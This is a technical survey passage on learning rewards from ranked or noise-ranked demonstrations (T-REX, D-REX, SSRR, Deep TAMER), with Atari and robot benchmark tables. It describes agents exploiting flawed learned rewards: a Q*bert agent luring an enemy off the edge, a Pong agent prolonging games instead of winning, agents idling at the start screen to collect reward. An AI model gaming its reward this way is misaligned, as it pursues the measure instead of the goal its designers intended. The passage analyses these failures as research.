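Brown and colleagues introduced T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation) a year after Ibarz and colleagues showed that agents can exploit a frozen reward model. T-REX learns a reward model from about a dozen recorded attempts at a task, ranked from worst to best, then freezes it and trains an agent on it without further human feedback. The attempts can all be poor, because the aim is for the agent to do better than the best of them.

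### Explaining a ranking

Brown and colleagues look for a reward that explains why some attempts rank above others, not one that justifies them all.

Suppose three recordings, ranked from worst to best, show a robot traveling 1, 2 and 4 meters in the same time. An agent that imitates the best recording will travel about 4 meters. A reward that fits the ranking must have a higher total for each recording than for the one ranked below it. A reward for forward speed does this, and an agent that maximizes it will try to go faster than the robot did in any recording. A reward of zero everywhere would make any demonstration optimal, but it doesn't fit the ranking because all three recordings would have the same total.

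But several different rewards can explain the same ranking. If the robot also leans further forward in the faster recordings, a reward for leaning fits the ranking just as well, and an agent trained on it may fall over. T-REX therefore assumes that whatever separates good attempts from poor ones also separates excellent attempts from good ones.

T-REX needs only the observations from each attempt, not the actions, so it could in principle learn from video. It learns the reward through ordinary classification, without interacting with the environment, and then trains the agent with one round of reinforcement learning instead of many.

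### From 12 games to 6,000 pairs of excerpts

For each Atari game, the researchers used 12 recordings, each of a full game. Ranking 12 recordings gives 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 ordered pairs, which is very little data for a network that has to interpret images. To get more, the researchers used a program that repeatedly picked two recordings at random and cut an excerpt of the same length, 50 to 100 observations, from each. The program labeled the excerpt from the higher-ranked recording as better. This produced 6,000 pairs for each Atari game.

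The reward network predicts a reward for each observation. It learns from the pairs of excerpts, using the same formula and loss as in 2017 but without ties or the allowance for random answers.

Many of the labels are wrong, because nobody looks at the excerpts and even a good player sometimes plays badly for a few seconds. Brown and colleagues accept this noise to get more training data.

The researchers avoid one kind of misleading label by never starting the excerpt from the better game earlier than the excerpt from the worse one. Otherwise, the program could pair a late excerpt from a poor game of Breakout, where some of the bricks are gone, with an early excerpt from a good game, where the wall is still complete, and label the untouched wall as better. They found that this rule worked better than cutting excerpts at random, probably because it encourages a reward that rises as the game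 progresses. A possible drawback is that the learned reward will also favor anything else that tends to appear late in a game.

Short excerpts did not work in Enduro, where the agents scored no points. For that game, the researchers used 2,000 pairs of nearly complete games, keeping only every third to sixth frame.

### Results on eight Atari games

The demonstrations came from PPO agents at different stages of training on the true score. In most games, the researchers saved a copy of the agent after every 50 updates and recorded one playthrough with each copy. They ranked the recordings by true score. T-REX agents never received the score, but the recordings and the ranking both depended on it.

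The researchers then trained new PPO agents on the learned reward for 50 million frames. For comparison, they tested two imitation methods: BCO, a form of behavioral cloning that infers the demonstrator's actions from the observations, and GAIL, an adversarial method. Because GAIL was very sensitive to poor demonstrations, they gave it ten demonstrations from the agent that had produced the best one.

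| Game | Best demonstration | Average demonstration | T-REX | BCO | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 686 | 3,336 | 568 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 14.5 | 221 | 13 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 40 | 587 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 6,742 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −15.6 | −2 | −21 | −21 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 627 | 32,346 | 150 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 373 | 747 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 333 | 1,033 | 88 | 370 |

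T-REX outscored the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four. BCO never reached the average demonstration's score, and GAIL reached it only in Space Invaders.

Each score is the average over 30 games for the best of three training runs, so a typical run probably scored lower. Someone using T-REX on a task without a score could not pick the best run this way.

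Brown and colleagues tested whether the learned reward extrapolates by comparing predicted and true total rewards for recordings that included much better games than any of the demonstrations. The two agreed well in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, but less well in Hero, Pong and Q\*bert.

In Space Invaders, for example, the image with the highest predicted reward among those the researchers examined showed every alien destroyed and the player's protective barriers intact, although no demonstration had cleared the screen. However, the prediction depended mainly on the barriers and not on where the player's ship was.

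In Hero, the player must get through a maze, blow up walls, rescue people and destroy enemies. Brown and colleagues attribute the score of zero to poor extrapolation and the complexity of the game. *SPLASH!* (2025) adds that different sections of a long game are hard to compare. Excerpts from different parts of a maze may have little in common, so the network has trouble learning what makes either good.

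### Q\*bert and Pong

The score in Q\*bert is 40 times that of the best demonstration, but it is not evidence of extrapolation. The agent found a repeatable way to score points by luring Coily, a snake that chases the player, into jumping off the edge. None of the demonstrations showed this, and the learned reward extrapolated badly to games better than those demonstrated. The agent was maximizing a faulty reward and happened to find a behavior that also earns many points in the real game. A different fault could just as easily have left it with no points.

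In Pong, the learned reward came to favor long, close games, which the demonstrations may explain. All 12 were losses, by 6 points (15 to 21) at best and about 16 on average. A narrow loss takes more rallies than a heavy one, so the higher-ranked games were probably longer. Because none were wins, the ranking contained no evidence that winning is better than prolonging the game. The agent's average of −2 still beats the best demonstration, but the reward gave it little incentive to win. Agents in the 2017 ablation study had similarly learned to avoid losing points in Pong without learning to win them.

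The researchers' scaling of the reward may have made this worse. They passed each prediction through a sigmoid function, which turns it into a number between 0 and 1, so the agent received a positive reward at every step. If losing ends the episode, such a reward encourages survival whatever the network has learned. Surviving longer also tends to raise the score in games like Breakout and Space Invaders. A test with a constant positive reward would show how much of the improvement comes from survival alone, but the published comparison includes only the two imitation methods.

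### Three simulated robots

Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant. They trained a PPO agent briefly on the true reward, saved it 100 times during training and recorded one trajectory from each saved version. They used only the worst recordings. For Hopper, Stage 1 uses the worst 9, Stage 2 the worst 12 and Stage 3 the worst 18. T-REX's reward came from five networks trained on 5,000 pairs of 50-step excerpts.

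The researchers added the standard penalty for large joint forces to the agents' learned reward. Christiano and colleagues had removed this penalty in 2017 because people can't see forces in a video. Agents trained on the penalty alone did not learn to move forward, so the learned part was necessary. But the penalty may have prevented some exploitation, since a strong enough penalty would discourage behavior like the arm-spinning that Tien and colleagues later saw in Reacher.

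The table shows how far the robots traveled, averaged over 25 trials. "Ranked by time" refers to a separate test in which the recordings were ordered by date.

| Task and stage | Best demonstration | T-REX | T-REX, ranked by time | BCO | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 | 23.6 | 8.4 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 | 57.1 | 26.3 |
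| Hopper 1 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 4.4 | 11.0 |
| Hopper 3 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 4.6 | 12.6 |
| Ant 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Ant 2 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 26.6 | 5.8 |

T-REX succeeded most clearly on Hopper. The robot never got further than 3.7 in the nine recordings, but T-REX agents reached 15.1, almost as far as agents trained on the true reward (15.9). Better demonstrations did not reliably help, since the agents did worse with the better ones in Stage 2 than with those in Stage 1.

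In the worst HalfCheetah recordings, the robot crawls. Agents trained on those also learned to crawl, but faster, and got less than a quarter as far as agents trained on the true reward (199). With the Stage 3 recordings, they learned a nearly optimal gait. The learned reward favored going further, but apparently also some of the demonstrator's style.

T-REX failed on Ant, where its Stage 2 agents traveled 7.3, compared with 54.6 for the best demonstration and 26.6 for cloning. The predicted reward was also less closely related to the true reward on Ant than on the other two tasks. One possible reason is that the researchers ranked the recordings by true reward but measured success by distance. Ant's true reward also depends on posture and force, so a robot that stands still can outrank one that moves forward clumsily.

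Two successes out of three may also overstate how well the method works. Tien and colleagues, who include T-REX's first author, attribute the good results on HalfCheetah to its simple true reward. They trained a reward model with the same formula on Lunar Lander, where an agent must land a spacecraft. The model was 94% accurate on new comparisons, but agents trained on it scored −747 on average, compared with 179 for agents trained on the true reward.

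### Human players and paid rankers

Most of these results describe programs learning from other programs. Brown and colleagues tested human demonstrations and human rankings separately.

The human demonstrations came from a public collection of games played by novices. For each of five Atari games, the researchers chose 12 recordings with different scores and ranked them by score.

| Game | Best novice game | Average novice game | T-REX |
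|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,600 | 1,275 | 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,360 | 818 | 551 |
| Q\*bert | 875 | 440 | 6,869 |
| Space Invaders | 470 | 290 | 1,092 |
| Video Pinball | 4,210 | 2,864 | 20,000 |

T-REX again did well in the simpler games but failed in games like Hero, where the player must navigate a maze while pursuing several goals at once.

To test human rankings, the researchers hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare the earlier recordings of PPO agents. The workers read a short description of the game's goal, watched two recordings side by side and chose the better one or answered "Not Sure". Six workers judged each pair. The researchers used the majority answer and dropped pairs without a clear majority, which left between 54 and 59 of the 66 pairs.

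| Game | Accuracy of the ranking | T-REX, human ranking | T-REX, true ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 63.0% | 3,457 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 88.1% | 253 | 221 |
| Enduro | 58.6% | 0.03 | 587 |
| Hero | 77.6% | 2.5 | 0 |
| Pong | 79.6% | −13 | −2 |
| Q\*bert | 75.9% | 66,082 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 80.4% | 655 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 84.7% | 1,005 | 1,033 |

Accuracy here means agreement with the true scores. The paper's main text gives the range as 63% to 88%, but this leaves out the driving game Enduro, which had the least accurate ranking. The workers' judgments on Enduro were little better than random guessing, which would be right about half the time.

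T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. The accuracy of the rankings alone does not explain which five. Beam Rider had the second-least accurate ranking, but its score did not drop, while Pong's score fell sharply despite a fairly accurate ranking. It may matter which pairs people get wrong, since confusing two equally mediocre demonstrations does less damage than ranking the worst above the best. The score in Q\*bert doubled, which is a further sign that it is a poor measure of the quality of the reward.

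Brown and colleagues regard these rankings as a worst case, because the workers had not played the games and some may have clicked at random. But no experiment combined human demonstrations with human rankings, and people would have to supply both for a task with no score.

### Swapped ranks and ranking by time

The researchers measured the effect of mistakes more systematically in Hopper's Stage 1. They started with the correct ranking and randomly swapped neighboring recordings, with nine runs at each noise level. T-REX performed well until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order, which is about five of the 36 pairs that nine recordings form. Swapping neighbors first mixes up recordings of similar quality, so human mistakes could do more harm at the same error rate.

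In another test, the researchers sorted the robot recordings by when the PPO agent had produced them instead of having them ranked, assuming that a learner improves with practice. The results were about as good as with the true ranking in most stages. According to the paper, T-REX still beat both imitation methods everywhere except in Ant's Stage 2, but by its own figures GAIL also did better in Hopper's Stage 3 (12.6 compared with 11.2).

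This suggests that an agent could learn a goal by watching someone practice. But the learner in this test was trained on the true reward, with an algorithm designed to improve steadily. People learning a new skill sometimes change their minds about what they are trying to do, or get tired and do worse.

### 66 comparisons against 3,400

Brown and colleagues point out that T-REX needs at most 66 comparisons, while the 2018 method of Ibarz and colleagues used 3,400. They also note that T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of eight games, compared with three of nine for the 2018 method.

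The second comparison favors T-REX because its demonstrations were so poor. On average, the 2018 demonstrations scored 38 times higher. In Q\*bert, a T-REX agent had to beat a score of 800, and a 2018 agent had to beat 99,450. The actual scores in the seven games that both papers cover are more informative:

| Game | Ibarz and colleagues | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4,100 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 85 | 221 |
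| Enduro | 1,200 | 587 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | −2 |
| Q\*bert | 14,000 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 747 |

T-REX scores higher in three games and the 2018 method in four. That is impressive for T-REX, given its poor demonstrations and about a quarter as much practice (50 million frames, compared with 50 million steps of four frames each). But the T-REX scores come from the best of three runs, while the 2018 scores are averages, and one of T-REX's three wins comes from the trick in Q\*bert. The learning algorithms also differ, so the differences in score don't come entirely from the reward.

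The figure of 3,400 is probably too low, because the quoted scores match those the 2018 agents reached with the full schedule of 6,800 comparisons plus automatic labels. The real difference in the number of comparisons may be twice as large.

However, T-REX doesn't necessarily save much time by using far fewer comparisons, because each one takes longer. In 2018, a person compared two clips of 1.7 seconds each and could judge about 750 pairs an hour, so 3,400 comparisons took about four and a half hours. T-REX ranks recordings of whole games. If each of the 12 recordings lasts five minutes, watching all 66 pairs takes 11 hours. Sorting the recordings into a list takes only about 30 comparisons, because the rest follow from the order, but that is still five hours of watching. Someone who can remember all 12 recordings after watching each once could finish in an hour. The test with paid workers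 used six answers per pair, or 396 judgments for each game.

A clearer advantage of T-REX is that people can rank the recordings in one sitting before training starts, so nobody has to be available for the days that training may take. But nobody can correct the reward afterward. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) criticizes T-REX for this, because an agent trained on a fixed reward can reach situations that the demonstrations never showed. Ibarz and colleagues had found that frozen reward models failed in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, and T-REX scored zero in both.

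A proof by Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, also shows that good demonstrations don't guarantee a good learned reward. They construct demonstrations that together come arbitrarily close to the best possible behavior, yet every reward that best fits the ranking rates some other behavior higher by a fixed margin.

### Later uses of T-REX

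T-REX produces a single reward function and gives no indication of how far to trust it. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, address this by sampling many reward functions that fit the same ranking. They keep all but the last layer of the network fixed, so the reward is a weighted sum of learned features. Because each demonstration's features need to be summed only once, a laptop can sample 100,000 sets of weights in five minutes. To check an agent, they calculate its total reward under every set. If the average is high but a substantial share of the totals is low, the average depends on one particular explanation of the ranking, which may be a sign of reward hacking. The check can't reveal a mistake that all the sampled reward functions share.

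*TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025), from the game company Electronic Arts, uses T-REX for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings. Game companies have plenty of recordings of players but often no reward function. TROFI ranks some of the recordings, learns a reward function from the ranking, uses it to label every step in the whole collection, and trains an agent on the labeled recordings.

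On 12 collections of simulated robot data, TROFI's normalized scores totaled 1,017, compared with 992 for the same algorithm with the true reward and 583 for behavioral cloning. The lead over the true reward comes from choosing the best share of recordings to rank for each collection separately. With the same share for all 12, the published scores total between 960 and 987, slightly below the true reward. That is still a good result, especially since ranking 5% of the recordings, only ten in one of the Hopper collections, was enough for a total of 963.

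Sestini and colleagues also tested TROFI in a 3D city where an agent has to ride an elevator, cross a bridge and shoot through a wall to reach its goal. TROFI scored 34.5, and the agent with the true reward scored 34.4. But an agent that received the same reward at every step scored 33.1, so we can learn little from this test about the quality of the learned reward. On a set of difficult robot-hand tasks, TROFI scored 128 in total and behavioral cloning scored 707. An agent trained with the true reward scored only 124, so the low scores there were due to the offline learning algorithm rather than T-REX.

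In these experiments, the researchers derived the rankings from the true reward rather than from people. They imitated human error by shuffling 20% of the recordings, which lowered the scores only slightly, from 92.5 to 90.0 on one robot collection and from 34.5 to 33.8 in the city.

T-REX has also been used outside games and robotics. Yang, Lozano and colleagues (2026), in *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents*, applied it at IBM to language-model agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. They collected 819 attempts of mixed quality, and another language model scored each one against the known cause of the fault. T-REX turned the resulting ranking into a reward for each step of a diagnosis, and a policy trained on this reward advised the agent which component to inspect next. Across the test scenarios, such policies ranked above those trained by behavioral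 cloning or on a reward for the final answer alone. The evidence is limited to six scenarios, and the ranking depended on already knowing the right answers, so T-REX helped to assign credit to individual steps but did not have to discover the goal.

*Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a T-REX reward to detect unusual decisions. The rankings come from adding different amounts of noise to an expert's policy.

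## Rankings produced by adding noise: D-REX (2019)

T-REX needs a ranking, and ranking recordings is tedious, especially when they are about equally good. Later in 2019, three of the four researchers behind T-REX introduced D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward EXtrapolation), which produces the ranking automatically. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) train a policy to copy the demonstrator, then make worse versions of it by replacing some of its actions with random ones. They assume that more random actions mean worse behavior, so they rank the versions by the amount of noise.

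### An example with four noise levels

Suppose the only recording shows a simulated robot running 10 meters, and nobody has said whether that is good.

1. Behavioral cloning trains a policy to repeat the recorded actions.
2. The clone attempts the task twice at each of four noise levels: 0%, 25%, 50% and 100%. At 25%, a random action replaces the clone's choice on about a quarter of the steps.
3. The robot might run about 10, 7, 3 and 0 meters at the four levels. The program doesn't use these distances. It simply ranks each run above every run with more noise. Four levels form six pairs, and each pair of levels gives 2 × 2 pairs of runs, so there are 24 ranked pairs.
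4. A reward model learns from excerpts of these runs, as in T-REX.
5. A new agent trains on the frozen reward model.

As in T-REX, a reward for speed would explain this ranking, and an agent that maximizes it may run farther than 10 meters. Anything equally common at every noise level doesn't help explain the ranking, so the learned reward doesn't need to depend on it.

D-REX only works for faults that added noise makes worse. If the demonstrator always drags one leg, the clone will too, and it will drag the leg most consistently in the runs with the least noise, which D-REX ranks highest. The learned reward may then favor dragging the leg.

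### When an agent can beat its demonstrator

Brown and colleagues prove that the new agent will outperform the demonstrator if

best possible total − demonstrator's total > ε_Φ + 2e / (1 − γ)

Both totals on the left are discounted sums of the true reward, so the left side is how much the demonstrator could improve. The demonstrator's total is an average over all the recordings, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will beat the best recording.

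On the right, e is the learned reward's largest error in any situation. Over a long run, discounted errors add up to at most e / (1 − γ), or 100e if γ is 0.99. The factor of 2 is there because the learned reward might underrate the best policy by that much and overrate the agent's policy by the same amount.

The other term, ε_Φ, measures how differently the agent behaves from the best policy. The theorem treats the learned reward as a weighted sum of features, with weights whose sizes add up to at most 1. Each policy collects a discounted total of each feature, and ε_Φ is the largest gap between the two policies' totals for any one feature. If the best policy collects 90 units of "upright", the agent collects 87, and no other feature differs by more, ε_Φ is 3.

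Suppose the true reward is between 0 and 1 at each step, γ is 0.99 and e is 0.01. The right side is then 3 + 2 = 5. If the best possible total is 95, the theorem guarantees that the agent will beat a demonstrator who averages 80, but not one who averages 92. If the error reaches 0.5 in even one situation, the second term alone is 100, and the guarantee can never apply because no demonstrator can fall short of the best possible total by more than 100.

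The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an agent may well improve without meeting it. Checking it requires knowing the true reward. It also applies to rewards learned by any method, so it is not a particular reason to use rankings.

### Why a ranking leaves fewer possible rewards

The argument for rankings is that they rule out more wrong rewards than demonstrations alone. Suppose an agent can choose between three outcomes, A, B and C, with true rewards of 10, 9 and −100. An expert always chooses A. A reward of 1 for A and 0 for the others explains this choice, but if A becomes unavailable, it gives the agent no reason to prefer B to C. The ranking A > B > C rules this reward out. Brown and colleagues use a similar example to prove that a reward can make an expert's behavior optimal and still miss large differences between other policies.

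Three outcomes can be ordered in six ways. The expert's choice leaves two of these orders possible, and the ranking leaves one. Brown and colleagues define a reward's ambiguity as the volume of the set of feature weights that fit the evidence. In this example, the ranking leaves half as much ambiguity as the expert's choice. They prove that a ranking of all policies never leaves more ambiguity than an optimal demonstration, because the ranking places the best policy above every other, which is all the demonstration shows, and also compares the others with each other.

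The proof requires a ranking that includes the best policy, but D-REX ranks only a mediocre clone and its noisier versions. That ranking could leave more ambiguity about the reward than a single optimal demonstration would.

A corollary estimates how many comparisons are necessary. If each random comparison eliminates half of the remaining wrong rewards, the share left after k comparisons is 1/2ᵏ, and removing x% of the ambiguity takes

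k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

Removing 90% takes log₂(10) = 3.3, so 4 comparisons. Removing 99% takes log₂(100) = 6.6, so 7.

These numbers are optimistic even for random comparisons, because the proof assumes that all wrong rewards are equally easy to eliminate. A reward that is almost right differs from the true one on few comparisons, so it tends to remain. With only two features and comparisons in random directions, the expected share left after k comparisons is 1/(k + 1), so removing 90% takes 9 comparisons and removing 99% takes 99. The halving rule is more accurate when there are many features, at least for the first few comparisons.

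Brown and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample random comparisons of this kind in practice, so they use noise to get a variety of examples instead. But excerpts from noisy runs all come from one clone, so thousands of pairs may repeat much the same comparison. If noise makes a robot slower and jerkier, the pairs mostly rank fast, smooth running above slow, jerky running, and we can't tell from them whether speed or smoothness matters. The corollary also assumes that every comparison is correct, but some excerpts get the wrong label, as in T-REX, and a wrong label may rule out the true reward.

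Kim and colleagues constructed a counterexample for T-REX in which nearly optimal demonstrations still lead to a wrong reward. It also applies to D-REX because both methods learn from their rankings in the same way.

### Results on nine tasks

Brown and colleagues tested D-REX on two simulated robots and seven Atari games. The demonstrators were PPO agents that had trained only briefly on the true reward. Each robot task had one recording of 1,000 steps, and each game had ten recordings.

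The researchers ran the clone 100 times per task, using 20 noise levels for the robots and five for the games. For the robots, they discarded pairs of runs whose noise levels differed by less than 30 percentage points, because these were more likely to be ranked in the wrong order. They then trained three reward networks, each on 5,000 pairs of excerpts. For each game, they used 40,000 pairs.

The new agents also used PPO. In the table, each D-REX score is the average of 20 runs for the best of three trained agents. The last column gives scores for an agent that received +1 at every step, whatever it did, to test whether the D-REX agents had learned more than survival.

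| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | D-REX | Cloning | GAIL | Constant reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,029 | 1,168 | 2,072 | 944 | 2,700 | not tested |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 188 | 973 | −116 | 85 | not tested |
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 7,220 | 1,269 | 1,778 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 35 | 59 | 95 | 30 | 0.3 | 69 |
| Enduro | 86 | 134 | 248 | 83 | 62 | 0 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | −9.5 | 8.6 | −3.4 | −5.3 |
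| Q\*bert | 770 | 850 | 22,544 | 1,014 | 738 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 801 | 530 | 554 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 539 | 930 | 1,123 | 427 | 365 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of the nine tasks. But agents trained on the constant reward also beat it in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, so much of the improvement in those games may come from staying alive. The evidence for a useful learned reward is strongest in Enduro and Seaquest, where an agent can survive indefinitely by doing nothing and agents trained on the constant reward learned almost nothing. Of the Seaquest images the researchers examined, the one with the lowest predicted reward shows the submarine one frame before a shark hits it.

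In Pong, the demonstrator usually won and the D-REX agent usually lost. Cloning, GAIL and even the constant reward did better than D-REX, and the paper does not explain why. The Q\*bert score again comes from a loophole in the game. In the other six games, Brown and colleagues report an average improvement of 39% over the best demonstration. That average includes a 168% fall in Pong, where percentages mean little because scores can be negative.

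The agents' lowest scores were also higher than the demonstrator's in every game except Pong. In Enduro, for example, the agent's lowest score was 152, compared with 37 for the demonstrator. These scores come from the best trained agent, though, so they don't show how badly training can go.

T-REX agents scored higher than D-REX agents in four of the seven games, although T-REX had worse demonstrations in all seven. This suggests that rankings produced by adding noise are a weaker guide than T-REX's rankings, which came from the true score, but the comparison is rough because the demonstrations differed.

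D-REX also needed an adjustment for Atari. The learned reward often gave the agent a small positive amount just for staying alive, and some agents waited at the start screen to collect it. To prevent this, the researchers added four recordings of a player doing nothing and ranked them last. They admit that this builds in some knowledge of the task. Assuming that doing nothing is bad is reasonable for an arcade game, but it may be the best choice in a dangerous situation.

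### Does more noise always make behavior worse?

Brown and colleagues support their assumption with a calculation. If the clone chooses the best action with probability β, and there are many possible actions, the probability of a mistake at noise level ε is about 1 − β(1 − ε). With β = 0.8, a run of 1,000 steps contains about 200 mistakes without noise, 400 at 25% noise, 600 at 50% and 1,000 at 100%.

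The calculation assumes that the clone is equally reliable in every situation and that one mistake doesn't affect the next. More mistakes also don't always lower the score. The paper includes a theorem that limits how much the clone's score can drop at each noise level, but it doesn't prove that the score drops further as noise increases.

The experiments give better support. In all nine tasks, the clone's average score fell almost steadily as noise increased, until it reached the level of random play. But Brown and colleagues found that in most Atari games, a clone without any noise often got stuck. In Breakout, for example, the player has to press a button to release a new ball, and a clone that fails to press it once may wait forever. A few random actions free the clone, so the researchers set the lowest noise level for Atari at 2%.

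In *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) trained agents fully on the true reward in five Atari games and five robot tasks, then measured how the agents' scores fell as they added noise. A sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) fitted the scores with an average R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit. The assumption they attribute to D-REX fitted less well, with an R² of 0.812.

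Chen and colleagues criticize D-REX for ignoring how much worse each noise level is. Suppose the learned rewards add up to 10 for the best of three runs and 0 for the worst. They prove that the training loss is smallest when the middle run gets 5. This holds whether the middle run had 50% noise or 1%, although a robot with 1% noise probably performs almost as well as one with none.

This is a fair objection to the size of the learned rewards, but D-REX spaced its noise levels fairly evenly, so its experiments did not include the extreme case. An S-shaped curve that falls throughout also supports D-REX's most important assumption, that more noise worsens performance. The main weakness of this evidence is that Chen and colleagues added noise to expert agents, while D-REX adds it to clones of mediocre ones.

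### Learning how much damage the noise does

Chen and colleagues developed self-supervised reward regression (SSRR) to use how much the noise damages performance as well as the ranking of the runs. SSRR starts with an adversarial method that learns both a policy and a rough reward from the demonstrations. It then adds noise to the policy, scores the noisy runs with the rough reward and fits an S-shaped curve to the scores. A new reward model learns to predict the curve's value for each run. The researchers also added noise while learning the rough reward, to make it more reliable on noisy behavior.

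The SSRR paper compared SSRR with D-REX on three robot tasks. The correlations in the table are between learned and true total rewards, averaged over five sets of noisy runs. The final scores come from an agent trained on whichever of the five learned rewards best matched the true reward. This selection is impossible on a task without a known reward.

| Task | Correlation, SSRR | Correlation, D-REX | Best demonstration | Score, SSRR | Score, D-REX |
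|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.941 | 0.845 | 1,085 | 2,853 | 1,619 |
| Hopper | 0.940 | −0.023 | 1,253 | 3,298 | 1,574 |
| Ant | 0.970 | 0.621 | 1,202 | 3,944 | 2,185 |

In a test by SSRR's developers, their rival method did better than D-REX on all three tasks, but D-REX still beat the best demonstration on each.

On Hopper, D-REX's learned reward was useless on average, with a correlation of −0.023. The clone, rather than the ranking, seems to be the cause, because SSRR did equally badly (−0.050) with the same cloned runs. When D-REX used runs from the adversarial policies instead, its correlation was 0.797 or 0.880, depending on the version, but the same change made it worse on Ant. The abstract reports an average correlation of about 0.75 for D-REX, apparently using the 0.797 for Hopper. The average with the cloned runs is 0.48.

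Like the 2017 researchers, Chen and colleagues let Hopper and Ant episodes continue after the robot fell. If episodes ended at a fall, as they usually do, even a constant reward would correlate almost perfectly with the true one. If Brown and colleagues kept the usual rule, part of D-REX's success on Hopper may come from survival, as on Atari.

SSRR also worked on a physical robot arm, which learned a table tennis topspin shot from five weak demonstrations. The arm succeeded in 75% of attempts, and its successful shots were 32% faster than the demonstrations. The researchers added smooth disturbances to the recorded movement because they could not send random speeds to the joints.

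*SPLASH!* argues that SSRR's adversarial step takes a lot of computation and tends to work poorly on complex problems, and that assuming an S-shaped curve may bias the result. *SPLASH!* therefore builds on D-REX instead.

### Other ways to produce bad examples

*Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021), by the developers of SSRR, describes two weaknesses of using noise to produce rankings. First, noise does little harm while a robot is idle and much more during a difficult movement, so two runs with equal noise can differ a lot in quality. Second, random behavior is not the worst possible. A simulated cheetah that moves at random stays roughly where it is, while one that runs backward scores lower, and a ranking made with noise may contain no examples of running backward.

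The researchers tried producing worse policies by giving the learner fewer demonstrations, a smaller network or a stronger penalty on the network's weights. On HalfCheetah, the weight penalty led to a score of 8,022, compared with 2,853 for SSRR with noise. On Ant, all three alternatives scored about 950, below the average demonstration (1,298), while SSRR with noise scored 3,944. Increasing the weight penalty did not reliably make policies worse, since policies with a penalty of 1 or 100 performed well and one with a penalty of 10 acted randomly. They concluded that probably no single way of making behavior worse suits every task.

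*Imitating the Imperfect* questions whether performance falls steadily as noise increases in more complex domains. It also objects that D-REX, like T-REX, uses a fixed reward. Its experiments do not include D-REX, so neither objection is tested directly.

Its own method learns from several demonstrators of unknown skill. A scoring model estimates how likely each recorded action is to come from a good policy, and the agent uses these estimates as its reward. The scoring model keeps learning from the agent's behavior and repeatedly updates the set of recorded actions it treats as good.

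These updates helped most when the demonstrations were poor. On Ant, when about 10% of the recorded actions came from a good policy, agents scored 5,932 with the updates and 3,316 without them. With 50% good actions, they scored 6,085 with the updates and 5,593 without. But when the updates continued throughout training, the scores fell to 1,018 with 10% good actions and 2,130 with 50%. The method treats all of the agent's own behavior as bad, so once the agent becomes good, errors build up in the reward.

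## Other ways of asking people, 2017 to 2019

D-REX generated rankings automatically. Other researchers in the same years still asked people for feedback, but in different ways. Some had a person praise or scold the agent while it was acting. Others had a program choose the most informative comparison, or make up behavior for a person to judge before any agent had tried it.

### Pressing "good" or "bad" while the agent plays

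In TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a method from 2009, a person watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval whenever they like. TAMER had only worked on tasks with simple inputs. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) added a deep neural network so that an agent could learn this way from Atari images.

The network predicts what feedback the trainer would give for each possible action, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. Unlike a reinforcement learning agent, it doesn't add up the feedback it expects later, because the method assumes that the trainer has already taken an action's consequences into account.

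The program also has to estimate which action a signal refers to, since the game runs at about 20 steps per second and people need time to react. Warnell and colleagues applied each signal to everything the agent had done between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier, or about 76 steps. The method worked less well when they assumed shorter delays, probably because trainers waited to see the result of an action before judging it.

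They tested the method on Bowling, in which the player positions a character, throws the ball and can make it curve once. Nine trainers each played two games, practiced giving feedback for ten minutes and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes. The agents' average score was higher than the trainers' after seven minutes and higher than a professional game tester's after 15. All nine agents at least matched their trainers, and six beat them. Standard deep reinforcement learning agents score only 35 to 70 out of 270 in Bowling, even after days of training on the true score.

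Fifteen minutes of play is about 18,000 steps, compared with 50 million for the 2017 Atari agents. But Bowling suits the method unusually well, because a throw involves few decisions and the trainer sees the result within seconds. In a game where a good move raises the score only minutes later, the trainer would have to recognize immediately that the move was good. Warnell and colleagues tested no other game, so their results don't show how often trainers can do this.

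### Approval depends on what the agent already does

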